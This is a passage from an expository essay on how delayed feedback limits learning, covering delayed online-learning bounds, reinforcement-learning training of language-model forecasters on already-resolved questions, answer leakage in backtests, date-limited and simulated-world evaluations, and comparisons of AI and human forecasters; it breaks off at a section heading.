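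They also use a technique that ignores the slowest cases. Suppose ten predictions out of 10,000 each wait 5,000 rounds and the rest resolve at once. The total delay is 50,000, whose square root is about 224. If the learner gives up on those ten cases, it adds at most about 10 to its regret instead, because each abandoned case can add no more than one round's loss. This works only when the slow cases are few, since giving up on 3,000 of them could add 3,000. It also limits only the learner's total loss. The remaining cases can still misrepresent how often events happen, as the questions that resolved early did.

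So far the benchmark has been a single fixed choice, which is a poor standard if the best choice itself moves. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, compare the learner with a moving target instead. When feedback arrives, it describes the target as it was when the learner made the prediction, and the target may have moved since. Their bound is of the order

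√(d × T × (P + 1))

where P is the total distance the target moves and d is the average delay, counted so that immediate feedback has d = 1. For 10,000 rounds and a target that moves a distance of 3, the formula gives 200 with immediate feedback and 2,000 with d = 100. For a target that stays still, the figures are 100 and 1,000. The same movement therefore adds 100 to the regret without delay and 1,000 with it. Wan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants.

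More data per round can reduce noise, but it cannot make old results current, so even a very accurate estimate of last year's risks can be wrong about this year's. *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that cares about the average loss in its worst cases, for example the worst 5%. A single result reveals little about such rare losses, so the paper's algorithms take many samples at each decision. Their performance bounds improve with more samples and with shorter delays, but in a slow domain it may only be possible to increase the number of samples.

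### Opponents who are also learning

The world also changes when other people or programs adapt to the learner. In a zero-sum game, where one player gains what the other loses, each player's best choice shifts as the other learns. If feedback arrives without delay and both players use "optimistic" algorithms, which guess the next round's feedback from earlier feedback, their combined regret can stay below a constant no matter how long they play.

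*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a delay of a single round can remove this guarantee for one standard optimistic algorithm. The guarantee depends on the guesses being nearly right, which happens when both players change their play only slightly from one round to the next. With a delay, the feedback concerns a move from several rounds earlier, and both players may have changed their play a lot since then.

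Their algorithm restores a constant bound on regret by pulling each new move towards several past moves, including those whose feedback has just arrived. When both players use it, each player's regret is on the order of the largest number of outstanding cases plus one. With a delay of 99, that is about 100 after either 10,000 or a million rounds, ignoring constants. Against an arbitrary opponent, the same algorithm keeps regret on the order of √(T + D), which is about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. The player does not need to know which kind of opponent they face. They also prove that BOLD cannot always match this second guarantee, however it assigns rounds to copies. For some patterns of uneven delays, its regret is larger by a factor that grows very slowly with the number of copies.

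How much delay limits learning therefore depends on both how much the world changes and how predictable the changes are. A changing world can be nearly as easy to learn as a fixed one if it changes smoothly and by a known rule. However, the theorem assumes smooth payoffs and two players who run the same algorithm. It also assumes that they receive feedback at the same time or tell each other which results have arrived. Competing firms rarely do any of this, so the bound for an arbitrary opponent is the safer guide for them.

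### Long training episodes

Learning is also limited by how much information feedback carries, which is easy to confuse with delay. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a language model can receive from two kinds of training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in an existing text and sees the right answer at once. Each token supplies at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model receives at most one bit per attempt, and only after finishing the attempt.

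Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard reasoning problem, and guesses a million for the longest software tasks that models could then complete about half the time. The model therefore receives at most one bit for every 10,000 to one million tokens it generates, and it receives a full bit only when its success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 90%, an attempt gives 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it gives 0.08.

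These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Ord accepts that partial credit could supply more than one bit, and that one bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Reinforcement learning had already produced large gains in mathematics and programming, so a low ceiling per token didn't prevent progress on the skills that developers chose to train. Ord guessed that it would instead lead to less improvement in other areas.

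All of these calculations concern the length of an episode, where more computing power helps, as it did with Heule's proof. Waiting comes up only in a remark by Steve Newman, which Ord quotes, about training models to manage month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way ..." Whether Newman's month is a feedback delay depends on how the model spends it. A faster model might finish in a day if the month consists of its own work, but faster chips will barely shorten a month spent waiting for suppliers to deliver and customers to respond.

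A model might write a ten-year forecast in 500 tokens and receive at most one bit of feedback when the outcome is known. The maximum feedback per token is 20 times that of a 10,000-token reasoning problem that also gives at most one bit, but the maximum per year is only a tenth of a bit.

### People who learn from slow feedback

Feedback delay also limits how often people can correct themselves. In a 40-year career, someone who gets results after a day can do so more than 14,000 times, while someone who waits ten years for results can do so four times.

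Laboratory studies suggest that people also learn less from each result when it comes late. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* reports that people who learned to sort items into categories were right 82% of the time if they received feedback immediately and 74% if it came later. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers excluded people who failed to reach a minimum standard, 17 from the deferred group and only three from the immediate group. Delays in a laboratory are much shorter than those in medicine or policy, so the experiment cannot show how much a wait of years would matter.

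The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and "wicked" when it is missing or biased. *is teaching a wicked game*, a post on the education blog Learning Spy, quotes two of Hogarth's examples. A meteorologist, who soon learns whether a forecast was right, works in a kind environment. An emergency-room physician works in a wicked one, because physicians there must decide quickly and often never learn what happened to the patient. Hogarth et al. (2015), in *Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned, and ask how well the two match. A long delay can weaken the match, because the first results to arrive may be unrepresentative and conditions may have changed by the time the rest arrive.

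A person can have quick feedback and still fail to become an expert. Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition works well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its regularities. The second condition requires long practice with prompt and clear feedback, so delay makes it harder to meet. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, medicine and firefighting meet both conditions fairly well.

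Kahneman and Klein regarded long-term political events as close to unpredictable. People who forecast these events lack predictable outcomes as well as quick feedback, so faster results alone would not make their intuition reliable. Larrick and Feiler argue more generally in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can supply accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Poor performance in a slow domain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of delay, unless someone has also checked whether the outcomes follow a pattern that a person could learn.

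## Training forecasters on events that have already resolved

A model learning from ten-year forecasts would normally wait ten years for its first feedback, but developers can avoid the wait by using the many questions whose answers are already known. A developer can pick a past date, give the model only information that was available by then, and ask about something that happened later. The developer can then score the answer immediately with a proper scoring rule. This procedure is called a backtest when its purpose is to measure a forecaster, but the same scores can also serve as rewards in training.

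The outcomes of the events must not appear in the text the language model has already learned from. That text stops at a date called the training cutoff, so events after it can stand in for the future. *OpenForecaster* explains that without such events, developers would have to wait at least weeks for a useful signal.

### How Future-as-Label works

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this method to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They prepared the questions and answers first and then trained the model on them:

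1. A program freezes a collection of news articles at a date t, leaving out articles with missing or unclear dates.
2. Using only these articles, it writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve after t.
3. A second language model, the resolver, reads later news and records whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts, and training does not change it.
4. The model in training, the predictor, reads the question and the earlier articles, reasons about them and gives a probability. It does this four times.
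5. Each forecast p earns a log score, which is ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not.
6. An update makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts in the group more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

The log score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. If the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens, their average reward is −0.81. The update depends on how far each reward is from that average.

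| Forecast | Reward | Difference from the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.79 |
| 40% | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +0.30 |
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.59 |

Comparing forecasts of the same event prevents a surprising outcome from counting against all four forecasts, but it does not show that 80% was the right answer. If the true chance was 20%, the update pushed the model in the wrong direction, and only the other questions can correct it. On average, four out of five events with a 20% chance will not happen, and those will favour lower forecasts.

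The training set had 5,120 questions with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test questions came later. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. A related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, so most of the improvement did not come from averaging out noise.

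At 32 questions per update, 5,120 questions are enough for 160 updates. If each update had to wait two weeks for its outcomes, 160 successive updates would take more than six years. The backtest removes that wait. But the questions covered events only days to several weeks ahead, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

### Rewards that encourage false certainty

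In an earlier experiment, described in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by a program. The reward was the negative Brier score, since lower Brier scores are better. The average of seven forecasts from the best version scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which was probably much larger. Market prices at the time of the forecasts scored 0.151.

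The usual form of the group comparison divides each difference by the spread of rewards in the group, which pushed the model toward extreme forecasts. For example, compared with a forecast of 90%, a forecast of 100% does better on the Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. The 100% forecast should therefore have the higher expected reward only when the event is more than 95% likely. But dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so the 100% forecast has the higher expected reward whenever the event is more likely than not. The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

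Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions. Search agents collected information on each question beforehand, and the model learned to turn their summary into a probability. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so the model was doing more than assuming that most events don't happen. Without the research summaries and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

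The 7-point gain calls for caution because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test questions. Even if no question appeared in both sets, training on events from the spring and summer of 2025 could have taught the model facts that helped it on the test. *Future-as-Label* avoided this problem by testing only on dates after the training period.

### Waiting one day for the answer

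In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not happened yet. At 20:00 each evening, their system gives a model questions that should resolve the next day. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system stores the forecast with the searches and reasoning that led to it. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

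Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days on 500 questions a day. They then tested each day's version of the models on the same 500 new questions on a single day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with more days of training. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities closely match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. The models could consult betting markets on the same events, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy the odds.

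A live system cannot leak an outcome that does not exist yet, and it can teach a model what to search for. But it also brings back the delay, so if questions take a year to resolve, each correction would take a year to test.

Even with a one-day delay, the system could not retrieve answers at 20:30 for an average of 35.65% of questions over five days, and it discarded those questions. At 500 questions a day, that is about 178 discarded daily. Some sources published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled.

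Discarding these questions favours events with punctual, standardised results, such as temperatures, prices and football scores. It also removes many of the plans that fell behind schedule, so the model gets little practice at predicting delays, which are common in long projects. This can distort the frequencies that the model learns. The bias differs from the one in questions that resolve early only if the answer is "yes", because here every question has a fixed date. Suppose 64 of 100 questions resolve on time and 19 of those are "yes", or 30%. The true rate is 23% if 4 of the missing 36 would have been "yes" and 44% if 25 would have been, and there is no way to tell which is correct from the resolved questions alone.

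Waiting longer would recover some of the missing answers. Han and colleagues wait two days before looking up outcomes in a separate daily benchmark. They could also wait in training, since the forecasts are already stored, but each late reward would apply to a forecast from an older version of the model. *Future-as-Label* has a milder problem with missing answers because it discards events that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence.

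### How answers leak into a backtest

Leakage means that a forecaster gets information about the outcome that it is not supposed to have. Paleka and colleagues found several ways this can happen in tests of language models.

Search engines can leak later information even when a developer asks only for pages published before a given date, because websites often update a page without changing its date or show recent headlines beside an old article. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page about the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Correctly dated pages can also leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with COVID-19.

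A fixed archive solves the first problem. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used an archive of roughly 10,000 web pages for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025, so that models could research them offline. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, instead gave models a tool for reading Wikipedia's revisions. An archive still needs a search tool, and modern search tools often use an encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings near one another. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that an encoder trained on later text can reintroduce the leak.

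The forecaster's own memory is harder to control. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of their meeting, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it could have learned than its stated cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work, because models cannot reliably tell when they learned something. The archive of Liptay and colleagues did not prevent this kind of leak either. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions' date.

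Questions written with hindsight can also give away their answers. One dataset, built from news reports, asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, and even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy. Hindsight also causes omissions. A company that closed in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so a program that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. *Future-as-Label* reduces these problems by writing each question from earlier articles only. Question quality also affects training. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions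 generated from news made a model worse, while training on a carefully selected set helped.

Finally, training on one question can leak information about the answer to an earlier one. A model that learns who won an election has also learned something about who won the primaries. Training in date order, with one pass through the data, prevents this. Turtel and colleagues did so in 2025 because repeated passes let the model memorise outcomes. But date order makes it harder to train long-range forecasting. By the time the model reaches a question that resolves in December, it has learned from events up to November, so it is trained to forecast only one month ahead, even if the question was asked years earlier.

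### What a ten-year backtest would need

A backtest's forecast horizon cannot be longer than the time since the model's training cutoff. In December 2026, a model with a cutoff in mid-2025 can be tested on forecasts up to about eighteen months ahead. A ten-year backtest needs a model trained on nothing written since 2016.

Researchers have begun to build such models by training them only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The fine-tuning examples came from documents of the same year as the cutoff, to avoid adding later facts. Tests of how well the models predicted text confirmed that their knowledge ended at the cutoff. The oldest could therefore be used to forecast more than ten years ahead, but the main test used daily news headlines to predict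 share returns. In that test, models trained on text from the outcome period had an advantage of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation, which no real investor could have had.

But later text does not always help. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared financial forecasts from models trained only on data up to the forecast date with forecasts from versions also trained on later data. In the American tests, the later versions usually did worse, possibly because patterns from later years did not apply earlier. The median difference was about 6% of the error of a simple historical average. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe results from their own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. These comparisons can help check financial backtests, but they do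 not measure skill at a ten-year horizon.

Models with much older cutoffs allow longer horizons. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* measured how improbable the model rated short descriptions of historical events. The events became more surprising after the cutoff, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then surprise levelled off. This shows that the model's knowledge goes out of date, but it is not a test of forecasting. Even a reader in 1930 who expected rapid progress in rocketry may have found a sentence about a satellite improbable, because "satellite" was rarely used in that sense.

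The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, a language model meant to have no information from after 1930, was asked about 2026 and described a Europe of a billion people and steamships that connect London and New York in ten days. It also described a second world war as unlikely. One wrong answer is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, and text written after 1930 may have affected even this one. The Daily Pac's *Meet talkie 1930 13b open weight LLM* (2026) reports that an earlier version had information about Roosevelt's presidency, and that the current one still has some about the Second World War. Later information can enter the training data because old books can have modern introductions or wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized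 by Google".

Two difficulties would remain even if a model had no leaks. Dated models are small and have little text to learn from, so a bad forecast could be due to an unpredictable decade or a weak model. Questions about the same decade are also not independent tests, however many there are. Most forecasts from 1931 about 1941 would depend on the Depression and the war, so a model that happened to guess right about those would score well on most of the questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date. But only nine full decades have passed since talkie's cutoff, and each would need its own model.

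Private records may offer an easier route. Lightning Rod, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, has trained a model on clinical notes, using events later in each patient's record as the outcomes. A current model cannot have memorised what happened to patients whose records were not in its training data, so a hospital with twenty years of unpublished records could run a ten-year backtest today. The backtest would work best for questions about differences between patients. It would be misleading for questions about a treatment that researchers found to be harmful after the forecast date, because the model's training data would include reports of the harm.

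### Simulated worlds

A simulation can produce new outcomes on demand, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The computer plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report on the state of the world. A model reads the report and answers questions such as how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. The computer then plays on and scores the answers. The model cannot have memorised the game, because it has only just been played. Errors on numerical questions were 4.8 times as large for forecasts 210 turns ahead as for forecasts 30 turns ahead.

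In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues published an expanded version of ForecastBench-Sim. It added a city simulator, Micropolis, and a disease simulator, Starsim, and replayed each starting position 1,000 times with different random events. Micropolis simulates ten years in about a tenth of a second, so 1,000 runs take less than two minutes.

Replays also make the scores much less noisy. Suppose a flood happens in 300 of 1,000 replays. Its probability is then about 30%, and a forecast of 50% has an error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The real world gives only one outcome, and three times in ten the flood would happen and make the 50% forecast look better than the correct forecast of 30%. Replays provide enough cases to study rare events too. On Micropolis events with an average probability of 1.5%, all 24 models guessed too high, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%.

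The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the replays start from the complete state of the world and the models are given only a report. But the missing information doesn't explain all of their errors. In the epidemic simulations without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that also used just the report.

### Growth that suddenly stops

Simulations also produced evidence that more capable models can make worse forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked models for a range of possible values for each quantity and scored them by how far the range was from the outcome. It then measured the rank correlation between these scores and the models' results on general benchmarks, where 1 means that more capable models always forecast better and −1 that they always forecast worse. In Freeciv, the correlation was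 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

Merrill and colleagues' proposed explanation is that capable models recognise accelerating growth and expect it to continue. Suppose weekly cases of a disease rise from 100 to 200. One forecaster recognises doubling and predicts 102,400 cases in week ten. Another adds 100 a week and predicts 1,100. If health measures hold weekly cases at 3,200, the first forecaster is wrong by 99,200 and the second by 2,100, although the first understood the disease better. Both would have been right on a yes-or-no question about whether cases would pass 1,000. The scoring rule therefore affects how the forecasters compare. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45.

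Two further experiments support this explanation. In 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, the correlation was −0.62. In series that grew linearly before a similar drop, it was +0.61. The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, although Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the growth had ended. They did not select the measles data this way, and across its 1,339 seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

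Naming the subject did not always improve the forecasts. Naming the country and starting date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

The November study by Lee and colleagues complicates the finding. More capable models generally did better, including on numerical Freeciv questions at every horizon, although the longest horizon was 150 turns instead of 210. The study also found that models set the upper end of their ranges too low. In the same measles seasons, the outcome at 20 weeks was above the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, compared with 25% for well-calibrated forecasts.

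Both results could be true if the models' forecasts are usually too low but occasionally far too high, since a few enormous errors can dominate an average. Five models had an average error of more than 100,000 cases on the 20-week measles forecasts, which is some evidence of such errors. But Merrill and colleagues wrote that the overshooting happened in routine seasons, which is hard to reconcile with outcomes that were usually above the 75th percentile. So it is too early to conclude that capability itself makes forecasts of growth worse. Anyone who uses a model for such forecasts has reason to check how often outcomes fall outside its ranges, and by how much.

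### Causal questions and the real world

People often want a forecast to help them choose between actions, but history shows the result of only one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be "yes" merely because a bad economy helps them win. In the game Freeciv, a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and compare what follows. Lee, Merrill and Karger did this by turning a civilization into a republic in one test and giving it 500 gold in another.

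The expanded study used Starsim to test models on how a vaccination campaign would change an epidemic. More capable models tended to answer better, with a correlation of 0.67. The study used Freeciv for an easier kind of question, in which models received one true fact about the future and revised their forecasts. When the fact mattered, they revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. No model beat a baseline that left out the fact and used the average frequency from other games.

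It is uncertain whether skill in simulated worlds carries over to the real one. The models' rankings in the November study agreed closely with two real-world leaderboards (correlations of 0.90 and 0.86) and weakly with a third (0.37). But this agreement could arise because a capable model does well on everything. After adjusting for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and the margins of error for all three included zero. Alexander argues more modestly that real forecasting is harder than forecasting a game, but that the gap between ordinary and causal questions may be similar in both. That would make Freeciv useful for finding out whether a model confuses cause with correlation, even if its scores there are weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere.

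Lee and colleagues suggested training models in simulated worlds, which could supply unlimited questions with immediate rewards, but they had not yet tested whether this improves real forecasts. The effect probably depends on the skill being trained. Estimating rare probabilities or revising a forecast by the right amount may work similarly in simulated and real settings. Knowledge of how a particular system behaves is less likely to transfer, because a simulator contains only the mechanisms its programmers included. For example, a model trained on a simulated drug trial could not learn about a side effect the programmers left out.

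## Judging long-range forecasts before they resolve

A city designing flood defences today may rely on a forecast for 2045, and it cannot wait nineteen years to find out whether the forecast was good. Backtests of AI forecasters do not yet reach that far, and skill in a simulated world may not transfer to the real one. But the city's engineers can still learn something about the forecast now by looking at the forecaster's record on shorter-range questions, checking whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, comparing the forecast with those of other skilled people, or examining the reasoning behind it.

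### The short-range record of AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as the best people. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). A single win could be luck, but AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

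FutureEval, a series of tournaments also run by Metaculus, compares people and machines more carefully. Metaculus describes the method in its report on spring 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' score is

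100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

For example, if the bots said 60% and the professionals said 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8) = −22.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' average score relative to the professionals rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 0.3% less. The summer difference was far from statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

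ForecastBench provides a third comparison. It tests AI systems against superforecasters, who were among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

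Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but it reasonably objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and mostly worked alone, with little updating. The institute adjusts for the difference in questions and concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. FutureEval avoids this problem because its professionals compete at the same time as the bots and work together.

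The other objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none had beaten the price after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either. Copying a good price is sensible when a question resolves in three months, but a forecaster answering a question about 2045 will rarely have one to copy.

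### Does short-range skill carry over?

These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months, and such questions may barely distinguish forecasters whose predictions would differ greatly over decades. Suppose one forecaster gives a treaty a 2% chance of collapsing in any year, another gives it 4%, and the second is right.

| Question | First forecaster | Second forecaster | First forecaster's expected extra Brier loss |
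|---|---|---|---|
| Will it collapse within three months? | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.00003 |
| Will it collapse by the end of 2045? | 32% | 54% | 0.05 |

The expected difference in score is about 1,900 times as large on the long question. A forecaster could answer thousands of short questions about stable treaties without anyone noticing the error.

Short-range questions also reward people for expecting little to change. In spring 2026, 67% of FutureEval's yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for forecasting the next three months, but it is less helpful when the forecast covers two decades.

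Luke Muehlhauser tried to score old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but difficult to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

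Tetlock's study of expert political judgment avoided most of these problems. Its questions had precise answers and horizons of up to 25 years. But only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005, so the "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy fell toward chance, but by less than he had expected from the common claim that the study shows experts do no better than chance after five years.

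Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to the longer forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). They chose matters that change slowly, which gave the experts a better chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise can therefore help over long periods, but success on one topic does not show that it will help on another.

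The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides newer evidence, covering two to three years. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

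The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The short-range results therefore gave no reason to prefer the high estimates to the low ones. Short-range skill might still help with long-range questions, since nobody yet knows whose estimates of risk are right. More of the questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test at eight years.

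### Baselines and sudden change

Simple statistical models can give reliable ranges much further ahead. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on annual data for ten economic variables in several countries. For variables that drift without returning to an average, a random walk was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. A random walk predicts that the variable will stay at its latest value, with a margin of error that grows with the square root of the time ahead. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the forecast's standard deviation is about 6 points after 10 years and 10 after 25.

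For variables that do return to an average, the AR(1) model performed well. It assumes that a fixed share of this year's gap from the average remains next year. If the share is one half, a gap of 4 points shrinks to 0.004 points in ten years, so the ten-year forecast is almost exactly the average. These forecasts can be well calibrated and still contain almost no information about the economy in a particular year, but they are useful as a baseline. If an adviser gives a much narrower range for 2045 than a random walk does, the city's engineers should ask what information justifies it.

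Historical baselines work badly when the rate of change shifts, as it has in AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. One from 2025 was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

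Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. A single 5% event would prove little, but the errors were mostly in the same direction.

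People who followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming benchmark, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%. But they underestimated annualised revenue for three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

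Accuracy in this survey also did not settle the disagreement over when machines will outperform people at every task. Forecasters who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A forecaster's short-range record is still worth checking, preferably in the same field and against two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the trend. A forecaster who is less accurate than both has shown no skill beyond what the rules provide. But a good short-range record is only weak evidence about a forecast for 2045.

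### Checking whether the probabilities contradict one another

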